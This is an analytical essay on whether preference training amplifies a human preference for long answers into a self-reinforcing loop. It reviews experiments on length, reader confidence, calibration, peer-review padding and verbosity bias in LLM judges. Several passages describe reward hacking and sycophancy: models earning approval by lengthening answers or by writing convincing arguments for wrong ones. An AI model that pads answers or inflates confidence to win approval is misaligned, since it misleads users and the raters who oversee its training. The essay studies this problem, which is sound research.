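# Whether preference training turns readers' preference for long answers into a self-reinforcing loop

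## The claim and the steps it depends on

In preference training, a late stage in building an AI assistant, developers show people called raters two answers to the same question, record which one they choose, and adjust the language model to write more answers of that kind. Readers are the people who later read the assistant's answers and decide whether to believe them. Once the assistant is in service, they are also called users. Both raters and readers may have a length bias, meaning a preference for longer answers beyond what the content justifies. If they do, training on raters' choices would make the assistant write longer answers, which readers would also prefer.

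Suppose someone asks an assistant whether it is safe to refreeze meat that has thawed in the fridge. The assistant could answer in 20 words: "Yes. Meat that thawed in the fridge is safe to refreeze, though it may lose some moisture and taste drier." Or it could give the same answer in 150 words, adding some lines on ice crystals and muscle fibre, a remark about bacteria in the cold, advice on wrapping, and a last sentence that repeats the yes. A reader would probably trust the long answer more, and that isn't foolish, since an explanation gives the reader something to check. But both answers are equally likely to be right. Unless the extra 130 words help the reader tell a right answer from a wrong one, the extra trust is misplaced confidence, meaning belief that exceeds how often such answers are right.

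The claim that preference training turns this tendency into a self-reinforcing loop has five steps.

1. Readers trust a longer answer more, even when it is no more likely to be right.
2. Raters choose longer answers for the same reason.
3. Training on those choices makes the model write longer answers.
4. Users grow more confident in the answers, and accuracy does not rise to match.
5. That confidence makes the next round of feedback favour length again, and more strongly than it otherwise would.

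Without the fifth step there is no loop. A bias passes from raters to the model and then to users, but goes no further. That may still be a bad result, but it is a different problem with different remedies.

The return path requires both that users' judgements reach the training data and that misplaced confidence changes what users reward. There is some support for the first claim. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes companies fine-tuning models on feedback from the people who use their products, as a cheap supplement to trained annotators. Paid raters who use assistants at home might also bring changed preferences to work. Neither channel is evidence that users who have come to trust long answers approve of them more than before.

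The claim also depends on raters preferring long answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), summarising earlier studies, lists favouring longer responses among the tendencies of preference models, which are programs fitted to people's choices. It adds that people overestimate how factual assertive responses are. These models could favour length because raters liked length, or because raters liked good answers that happened to be long.

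### From paired choices to a trained model

The main form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. This model then writes two answers to each of a set of prompts, and raters mark the better one. Developers use these ratings to fit a reward model, a second network that scores any answer. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that score highly.

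What ties scores to choices is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose the reward model gives the 150-word answer about meat a score of 1.4 and the 20-word answer 1.0. The gap is 0.4, and σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so the formula predicts that raters will pick the long answer about 60 times in 100. Fitting reverses this calculation, so if raters pick the long answer 60 times in 100, the fitted gap is about 0.4. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction, because the formula uses only the gap.

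The formula doesn't include the rater's reason for preferring an answer, so two raters who choose the same answer for different reasons produce the same data. One may have wanted the advice on wrapping. The other may have been unable to judge either answer and taken length as a sign of thoroughness, which is how *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the preference for long answers.

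The last stage of RLHF maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π_ref the model from which training started. E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The lower β is, the further the policy can move from the starting model to increase its reward. The penalty applies to any departure from the starting model, so it restrains length only to the extent that the starting model was unlikely to write long answers.

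Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. DPO has the same objective as RLHF, so if readers' choices favour long answers, it can also train the model to favour them.

### Passed on, amplified or self-reinforcing

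The objective has an exact solution, which shows how the same preference among raters can have quite different effects. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the long or the short version of an answer, the two versions are equally good, and the reward gap is still 0.4.

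With β at 1, the odds of a long answer become e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1. The policy writes the long version 60% of the time, exactly as often as raters prefer it. This is a bias passed on once. With β at 0.1, the odds become e^4, about 55 to 1, and the policy writes the long version 98% of the time. Raters' taste is the same as before, but training has amplified it. (Real training only approximates the ideal solution, and real answers differ in much besides length, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and predict nothing.)

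One would show that raters passed on a bias by training the same model twice, once on their ordinary choices and once on choices balanced for length, and finding longer answers only after the first. To show that training amplified the bias, one would also have to find that the model favours length more than the raters do, and this preference should grow as training optimises harder for the reward.

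A bias in raters also does not automatically lead to amplification. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies models' tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but its central theorem holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, which could include length. Training makes a behaviour more common on a given prompt exactly when, among the starting model's answers, the behaviour correlates positively with the exponential weight that the reward assigns. If the starting model almost always or almost never behaves that way, the shift is close to zero because its answers vary so little in that respect.

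Selecting answers by reward can make a trait more or less common, depending on which answers the reward favours. When Shapira and colleagues scored agreeing and correcting answers with public reward models, the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then drew several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made agreement more frequent on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less frequent on those where the reward favoured correction. So a claim that preference training lengthens answers needs evidence that the reward favours long answers on the prompts in question, and by how much.

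A self-reinforcing loop requires the taste itself to change, which neither of these outcomes involves. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop formally. Users choose among a model's outputs, the chosen outputs train the next model, and after each round users' preferences move a set fraction of the way towards the average of what the new model produces. If training relies on these choices alone, an output with a large enough initial advantage, in both the model and users' preferences, displaces all the others. If training also includes enough data from a fixed outside source, the system settles at the same point wherever it starts. Wei and colleagues assume the drift in users' preferences. They cite evidence that AI writing tools shift people's opinions and style, but their experiments, on small image generators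 and the old language model GPT-2, don't examine readers' confidence or the length of answers.

It would be easy to mistake steadily lengthening answers for such a loop. Go back to the example with β at 1, hold raters' taste at 60 in 100 for ever, and let each round of training start from the model that the last round produced. The share of long answers goes from 50% to 60%, then 69%, then 77%. Nobody's taste has moved; the same push has simply been applied to a model that had already given way to it. (If every round started again from the original model, the share would stay at 60%.)

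The best evidence would therefore come from users. Researchers could give one group an assistant that writes long answers and another group one that writes short answers, then after some months ask both to choose between the same pairs of answers. If the first group now favours length more than the second, and developers train the next model on choices like theirs, the loop is complete. If the two groups choose alike, users' taste is not driving a loop, even if answers have grown longer. The first group might also have tired of long answers, in which case the feedback would favour shorter ones.

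### Calibration and discrimination

Two common measures of misplaced confidence are calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions and gets six right. A reader who doesn't know which ones are right gives six of the answers an 80% chance of being right and the other four a 30% chance. Five of the six answers rated 80% are right, as is one of the four rated 30%. The reader is well calibrated because their average confidence is 60%, the same as the assistant's accuracy, and each confidence level is close to the share of those answers that are right (80% against 83%, and 30% against 25%).

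The AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination by comparing every right answer with every wrong one. A pair counts as one point if the right answer got the higher confidence and half a point if the two tied. Here the 24 pairs total 19 points, which gives an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

If the assistant now pads all ten explanations and the reader's confidence in each answer rises by 15 points, to 95% or 45%, the order of the answers doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.79. Average confidence is now 75%, but still only six of the ten answers are right. Expected calibration error, the usual summary of miscalibration, is the average distance between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, weighted by the number of answers at that level. It rises from 0.04 to 0.15. The reader is more confident but no better at spotting errors, which is the pattern that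 Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) reported for longer explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

### Two hypotheses about overconfident explanations

Steyvers and colleagues also hypothesized the link to preference training but did not test it. They had noticed that the probabilities a language model assigns to its answers track accuracy fairly well, but the explanations it writes do not convey its uncertainty. They suggested that RLHF reproduces whatever biases people have when choosing between explanations. Because people prefer detailed and generally longer explanations, a model trained on their choices may write ones that are "overly convincing".

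The support they cited for that preference is weaker than their sentence implies. One of the two studies is about how people judge one another's knowledge from their use of language, and the other is about preference labels given by language models. Neither deals with human raters choosing between an assistant's answers. The hypothesis also stops at the reader being misled, and doesn't include a step in which the reader's confidence feeds back into training.

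Their rival hypothesis does not involve raters. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each conditioned on the text before it. Steyvers and colleagues conjectured that once a model has given an answer, it produces the text that best fits that answer, and that this text is assertive. They compared this to the way people think better of an option after choosing it. Their multiple-choice set-up would have favored this mechanism, because they first took the model's most probable answer and then prompted the model again to explain it.

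If the assertive tone comes from raters' taste, explanations should sound surer after preference training than before it, and training with different raters should produce a different model. If it comes from commitment, a model with no preference training should already write this way, and asking for the reasoning before the answer should help. Both hypotheses could be true, though commitment explains an assertive tone more naturally than it explains length. To the extent that the commitment hypothesis is right, some of users' misplaced confidence has a source that changing the raters or their choices would not remove.

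## An experiment on readers: the same answers at three lengths

The most direct evidence that readers trust longer answers more comes from an experiment that Steyvers and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. They collected language models' answers to several hundred questions, had each model explain its answers at three lengths, and asked people how likely each answer was to be right. The answer to a given question was the same at every length, so if people trusted it more when the explanation was longer, the explanation must have been the cause.

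### Nine versions of each explanation

The experiment had three parts, each with its own model and participants. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a couple of words.

Steyvers and colleagues first recorded how confident the model was in each answer. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". Participants never saw these probabilities.

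They then prompted the model to explain the answer in nine ways, combining three levels of certainty with three lengths. Each version opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They set no length limit for the long versions and asked for as few words as possible in the short ones. The shortest versions gave only the phrase and the answer, without a reason.

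| Model | Questions | Participants | Long (median words) | Short (median words) | Phrase only (median words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 60 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 60 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | Short answer | 59 | 95 | 24 | 9 |

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. Each saw 40 questions, with one version of the explanation per question, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Across the group, every question appeared about equally often with each version, so the long explanations were not paired mainly with easier questions.

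The model wrote the long explanations without instructions about length, so the experiment compares its usual, unpadded explanations with shortened ones.

### More confidence, no better judgement

Participants were more confident in an answer with a long explanation than in one with a short explanation, and more confident with a short explanation than with the phrase alone. Steyvers and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which were 25 for long over short explanations and above 100 for short explanations over the phrase alone.

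A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is a difference, divided by their probability if there is none. A factor of 25 means that the data were 25 times as probable if the longer explanation changes confidence as if it doesn't. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the odds of a difference at 25 to 1, or about 96%. A sceptic who started at 1 to 10 should end at 2.5 to 1, or about 71%. By the usual convention, a factor between 3 and 10 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong. The factor doesn't measure the size of the difference, though, and a small difference can produce a large factor if enough people take part.

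Full explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones any better than a bare nine-word phrase did. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the phrase, with a Bayes factor of 0.23, so the data were about four times as probable if the two were equally good. Steyvers and colleagues interpret this as evidence of no difference in discrimination, which a Bayes factor can provide, unlike an ordinary significance test. Readers who saw only the phrase still had the question, the proposed answer and whatever they knew about the subject.

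The evidence on discrimination is weaker than the evidence on confidence. The researchers assigned the wording without regard to accuracy, so a wrong answer was as likely as a right one to open with "I am sure". The wording had a strong effect, with Bayes factors above 100 at each step in all three parts of the experiment, so it changed people's confidence for reasons unrelated to accuracy. This would have pulled every AUC towards 0.5. Each person also saw only about 13 questions at each length, so individual scores are imprecise. A modest benefit from longer explanations could have gone unnoticed, though a large one probably would not have.

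An earlier experiment in the same paper measured more cleanly how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones in ordinary conditions. A separate group of 122 participants read the models' default explanations, with no instructions about certainty or length. Their AUC was 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.60 for PaLM2 and 0.59 for GPT-4o, while the models' confidence had AUCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. Readers therefore learned little about the models' uncertainty from the explanations.

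These participants were also overconfident, at least on the multiple-choice questions, though it is harder to say by how much. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, so many were hard. GPT-4o answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 that participants saw. A participant whose expectations were reasonable for everyday use would have looked too trusting on those 336. This doesn't undermine the comparison between lengths, since the same questions appeared at every length.

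### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If readers respond to wording, an assistant could use wording to tell them truthfully how confident it is. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with a rule that picks an explanation based on the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, the rule picks the "not sure" explanation when confidence is 0.65 or lower, the "somewhat sure" one when it is between 0.65 and 0.75, and the "sure" one when it is above 0.75.

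They tested the rule on the ratings they already had, discarding every rating in which the participant had seen the wrong wording for the model's confidence. Each question had appeared about equally often with each wording, so this would leave roughly a third of the ratings. They then compared the remaining ratings with those from people who had read default explanations.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
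|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination (AUC, higher is better)** | | | |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |

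Both measures improved for all three models. The figures somewhat overstate the gains, because the researchers picked the thresholds that worked best on these same ratings. But when they averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, readers still had an AUC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203, both better than with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people applied the same rule to explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure, and the gains were similar.

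The rule did not help participants answer the questions. In the multiple-choice parts, they also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and across these experiments they picked the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to readers who can't find a better one. Outside the experiment they could look it up or ask someone, but the set-up did not allow this.

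In the university's announcement, UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers said that with some tweaks developers could train these tools to write explanations that help users gauge uncertainty. That is plausible but goes beyond the experiment, which changed prompts and didn't train any models. The rule ignored length and pooled long explanations with short ones, so some misplaced confidence can probably be removed without shortening answers. Training a model to be brief also risks changing how sure it sounds, as happened in a training run with a length penalty that a later section describes.

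### What the short versions left out

One question was what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. The correct answer is their velocity. In its long "sure" explanation, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts now move together, cited the conservation of momentum, and ruled out two other options because the carts have different masses. In its short "sure" explanation, it wrote that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is false. The short "not sure" explanation ended by giving a different option as the correct answer.

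The model wrote each explanation separately rather than cutting filler from the long ones, and the short explanations had fewer reasons and sometimes worse ones. A reader who remembered some physics would have been right to prefer the long explanation of the carts. The difference between the bare phrase and a short explanation is even less about length, because the bare phrase gives no reason.

Steyvers and colleagues think readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue to accuracy. The flat AUC fits this account, but readers may instead have followed the arguments and found them convincing, since a language model can also write a convincing argument for a wrong answer. In either case, confidence would rise for right and wrong answers alike.

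If length alone is enough to win readers' approval, a model in training can gain it by adding any text at all, but if readers need reasons, the model has to produce arguments that look sound. The experiment did not add sentences without arguments to a short explanation or fit all the reasons from a long one into fewer words, either of which could help show which account is right.

The study also relied on people who mostly couldn't check the answers. How participants rated their own expertise made no clear difference. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people who rated themselves above 50% on a topic had an AUC of 0.600 on it, against 0.579 for the rest. But people who think they know high-school physics aren't necessarily experts, and an expert might well find a flaw in a long explanation that a short one would have hidden. Steyvers and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to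 open-ended questions with longer answers.

The models are also old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only about half of the selected questions right, and people have since had years of practice with better assistants. The length effect may persist with better models and more experienced readers, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Detail, extra words and persuasive explanations

More recent studies have varied what an AI's answer contains, though none of the three described here isolates length. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 participants judged factual claims and matters of opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI's response, and judged them again. The less detailed responses had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while the more detailed ones had at least two of each. The responses also varied in tone, which was hedged,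 neutral or emphatic.

Detailed responses in a neutral tone were associated with the largest changes of belief. Emphatic responses also moved people towards the AI's position but were less likely to make them switch sides. Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that people trusted the surest wording most. But that wording, "I am sure", is milder than the "undoubtedly" and "I can confidently say" in Wu and colleagues' emphatic responses, so expressing more certainty may stop making answers more persuasive beyond some point.

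Detail of this kind also makes a response longer, so the result is consistent with a length effect. But it can't show misplaced confidence, because the AI was always right about the factual claims and the opinions had no right answer. The share of factual claims that participants judged correctly rose from 63% to 80% after they read the AI's responses. Wu and colleagues show that added facts and sources persuade people, as we would hope if the facts are true.

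The evidence against a simple length effect comes from a study in which the extra words contributed very little. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a city that needed flood barriers and told 407 participants that experts had recommended setting aside a risk budget. Participants then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, a much newer model, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risk. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but it was warm with some participants, using praise and emojis, and tailored its explanations to some participants' jobs or hobbies.

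Tailoring lengthened the average answer from 98 words to 119 by adding background references and analogies that had no bearing on the budget. With a neutral tone, participants' confidence in the experts fell by 11.5 points out of 100 after untailored answers and by 4.4 after tailored ones, so the shorter answers were more persuasive. When Yazan and colleagues added answer length to their statistical model, length did not significantly predict the change in confidence (β = −0.064, p = 0.38). They suggest that the irrelevant material may have diluted the arguments.

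This is closer to padding than anything in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, and its result points the other way. But the evidence is weak. Length changed along with the tailoring instead of being randomised separately, and people may have disliked having flood barriers explained in terms of their hobby. Lengthening an answer by a fifth is also a much weaker test than making it three or four times as long. And the study measured confidence in the experts, which can fall for reasons other than belief in the assistant.

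The most important evidence on misplaced confidence is how explanations affect people when the answer is wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The participants were in five groups of about 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

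| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| A case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only in part. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so people got better at telling the two apart. Only one-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation, by about four points. Each group made roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers, so each percentage could easily be off by five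 points through chance, and even the apparent advantage of hearing both sides needs a larger study to confirm it.

The researchers didn't control length, but a summary is shorter than the reasoning it summarises. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than those who saw the summary (75% against 66%) and slightly more wrong ones (54% against 51%). This is consistent with longer text raising acceptance in general, although the extra text here may have been somewhat useful.

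Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided cases but for only 56.5% of the full reasoning traces, the lowest figure of all. This matters for the loop because users' approval would feed back into training. If users rewarded length itself, the traces should have done well. These participants seem to have preferred a tidy argument for the answer, even though it was written by a different model that had no part in producing the answer.

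### Ranked side by side or rated one at a time

In all of these experiments, people judged one response at a time, as users normally do, whereas raters usually compare two. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) had the same people do both, and the two methods gave very different results.

The 99 participants imagined that they were reporters choosing a headline with help from an AI. They read suggestions with various kinds of explanation and rated their agreement with statements such as "I trust this assistant" on a five-point scale. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.60), or to how sensible or useful people found the response. Participants then ranked groups of the same kinds of response by trustworthiness, and almost every difference was significant. Responses with an explanation ranked above those without one. Explanations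 that the model had made up on instruction ranked below genuine ones, a difference that did not appear when people rated responses one at a time.

One weakness of the ranking result is that the response "without an explanation" included a statement that the model had thought carefully about its answer, and some participants commented that such claims reduced their trust. They may have ranked the response lower because of that claim rather than because it lacked an explanation. Sharma and colleagues also varied the explanation but not its length, and some participants said that concise answers helped earn their trust.

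Even so, the contrast matters for two steps of the claim about preference training. First, comparing answers can bring out a preference that hardly affects people who see only one, so raters' choices could teach a model to explain more, or to write more, without making its users much more confident. Second, when a developer collects users' judgements, asking them to choose between two answers would pick up more of such a preference than asking whether they liked the one they got.

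The null result for single ratings doesn't prove that explanations have no effect there. Average ratings were close to 4 out of 5, which left little room for higher scores, and a non-significant test, unlike a low Bayes factor, is not evidence of no difference. Steyvers and colleagues also had people rate answers one at a time, using factual questions and a probability scale, and did find an effect of length.

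Participants could still compare explanations of different lengths. Each saw explanations of every length over 40 questions, so a 115-word explanation might come just after a nine-word reply and look thorough beside it. Someone who uses a single assistant, whose answers are all about equally long, has no such contrast. If the effect depends on that contrast, an assistant that lengthens all its answers would gain less trust than the experiment suggests, and users might simply get used to the new length. Giving each group of participants explanations of only one length would test this. The closest thing to such a test is the study by Palod and colleagues, where each person saw only one kind of explanation. Those who read the full reasoning accepted 64.5% of all answers and those who read the summary 58.5%, a gap too small to rule out chance with so few people. Raters often see a longer and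 a shorter answer on the screen together, so they do have the contrast.

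## Whether raters choose longer answers for their length

In most collections of human choices between two AI answers, the chosen answers are longer on average than the rejected ones. Raters may have chosen them for their length, but the same difference would appear if raters cared only about content and the longer answers had more of it.

In a hypothetical comparison, raters see 100 pairs of answers to questions with several parts, and one answer in each pair is longer. They choose the answer that covers more of the question 80% of the time, and they choose at random when both cover the same amount.

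| | Pairs | Longer answer chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer covers more | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Both cover the same | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Shorter answer covers more | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All pairs | 100 | 62 | 62% |

These raters choose the longer answer in 62% of pairs, even though length itself makes no difference to them. A length bias would be easiest to see in the middle row, where the extra words add nothing and raters without the bias should choose the longer answer half the time.

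In real data, the tendency is about this strong or weaker. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen answer is longer in 58% of pairs in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The difference in average length can be tiny, as in the data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), where chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

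Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones across 14 preference datasets, and took this as a sign of length bias in human labelling. But people did not make all of those choices. In one dataset GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers, and in another a reward model selected them.

Raters also have good reason to want long answers to some questions. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), summarising earlier work, describes two methods for making reward models less sensitive to length. Both more than doubled the models' failure rate on prompts where raters favour the longer answer.

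### Peer reviews padded to nearly three times their length

The best test of whether people reward length itself comes from scientific peer review. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews, each of a different paper, from the 2022 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and lengthened them by hand without improving them. They repeated the summary in other sections, turned headings into introductory sentences, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice ratings as text. They also added "First of all, in my opinion" to the start of one list item. The average review grew from 268 words to 755.

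The 458 evaluators had been reviewers or meta-reviewers at the same conference but had not seen these reviews. Goldberg and colleagues gave each evaluator one paper with either the original review or the padded one, chosen at random, and did not mention length. Evaluators scored the review's overall quality from 1 to 7 and rated it on four criteria using five-point scales.

| | Rise in mean score | Chance that the padded version scored higher |
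|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.56 | 64% |
| Covers all the required aspects | 0.83 | 71% |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 | 60% |
| Supports its judgements | 0.31 | 59% |
| Understands the paper | 0.25 | 57% |

The percentages compare every score for a padded review with every score for the original, counting ties as half, so 50% would mean that padding had no effect. For overall quality, the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 69%.

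Padding raised the average overall score from 3.73 to 4.29, on a scale where 3 is "fair" and 4 is "good". The researchers also fitted a statistical model to evaluations of other reviews from the conference, to separate each review's quality from its evaluators' leniency and from chance. In that model, the standard deviation of review quality was about 0.76 points, so padding a review raised its score about as much as improving its quality by three quarters of a standard deviation would.

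Unlike most participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, these evaluators were experts with the paper in front of them, but padding still raised the scores they gave, by 0.58 among reviewers and 0.39 among meta-reviewers. With only 124 meta-reviewers, that difference could be due to chance.

The padding did have some relevant content by the questionnaire's standards, though. Under its guidelines, a review with good coverage comments on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and the researchers had copied ratings of such things into the text. This may partly explain why coverage scores rose most. The questionnaire also gave "a short and dismissive review" as an example of the lowest score, which could have drawn evaluators' attention to length.

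Goldberg and colleagues point out other limits. The evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in a study, and their scores had no consequences, so they may have read less carefully than they would for a real decision. The evaluators also hadn't reviewed the papers themselves.

The setting differs from preference training in two more ways. A peer review is evidence of someone's effort, so evaluators may have rewarded length as a sign of diligence, which matters less in an AI's answer about thawed meat. Each evaluator also saw only one version, whereas a rater comparing both might notice that the extra 487 words add almost no new information.

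### Summaries compared at equal length

Researchers noticed early on that length could affect raters' choices between AI outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries. Raters preferred the largest model's summaries to those the posters wrote themselves about 70% of the time, but the model had also learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the figure to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the model's advantage over a same-sized model trained only on example summaries.

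Those five percentage points may not all be bias. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who can't read it, and a longer summary can convey more. Raters scored the model's summaries higher on every measure of quality, especially coverage. Controlling for length removes the benefit of that extra coverage along with any preference for length itself.

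In a later project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), researchers asked raters to judge how well each summary used its own length. Raters were to compare a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, for example, as if those had been the writers' limits. Under this instruction, length had no significant effect on rated quality. Raters can apparently set length aside when asked, which suggests that those who favour longer summaries may be deliberately choosing more information. However, there was no comparison group without the instruction, so it's unclear how much difference it made.

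### People and language models as judges

Many developers now use language models, called LLM judges, to compare answers in place of human raters. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), Saito, Wataoka and colleagues asked whether these judges favour length more than people do. They had GPT-4 judge pairs of conversations from Anthropic's dataset, in which people also tended to choose longer answers. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but often disagreed when they had chosen the shorter one.

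Saito and colleagues measured a model judge's verbosity bias as its rate of disagreement with people when they chose the shorter answer, minus its rate when they chose the longer one. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. They concluded that GPT-4 prefers longer answers more than people do.

But a judge that ignores length can get the same score. Suppose a judge of the 100 invented pairs above always picks the answer that covers more of the question, and picks at random when the two are equal. It disagrees with the raters in 12 of the 62 pairs where they chose the longer answer (19%), and in 20 of the 38 where they chose the shorter one (53%). Its verbosity bias is 0.33, which matches GPT-4's by coincidence. When longer answers are usually better, a judge can get a high score partly by correcting the raters' mistakes.

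Hu and colleagues tried to separate length from content by splitting a judge's preference into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer, which they measured by conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is, given the question). They assumed that a judge rates an answer more highly as the sum of the two increases.

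They then had GPT-4 write answers under different instructions and compare each one with its ordinary answer. Answers pasted three times lost more often than they won, as did answers full of broad, unrelated details. Thorough answers won about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4 therefore did not favor every kind of longer answer, though entropy doesn't measure whether the extra information was useful or true.

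Twenty-five experts in language models judged the same kinds of answers. The table shows how often each kind beat GPT-4's ordinary answers.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% |

GPT-4 liked the detailed answers slightly more than people did, as Saito and colleagues would predict, but people disliked the concise answers even more than GPT-4 did. The concise answers gave only the most important points, so they had less content as well as fewer words. When Hu and colleagues compared the concise answers with others of similar length, people chose the concise ones 29.6% of the time. Much of their disadvantage had therefore come from being compared with longer answers, but the comparison doesn't show whether people preferred those answers for their length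 or their content.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from completeness more cleanly by testing LLM judges on two sets of answer pairs. One set paired an answer with the same answer plus filler, and the other paired a complete answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length. Three of the judges tended to prefer the padded answer, but they also picked the complete answer over the cut one at least 88% of the time. A judge can evidently favour both completeness and length, so showing that raters like fuller answers doesn't rule out a length bias.

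### When people prefer the shorter answer

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared people with reward models on pairs of answers meant to differ only in length. They took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on AI answers, and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to be longer without changing anything else, and rewrote the long version to be shorter again. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so any oddities that rewriting introduces should affect both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

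People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while four reward models preferred it in 60.1% on average. This is the most direct evidence that raters don't choose AI answers for their length, at least when the question is short and raters can see both answers. Not all reward models prefer longer answers, since *One Bias After Another* (2026) found recent ones that favour concise wrong answers over correct ones.

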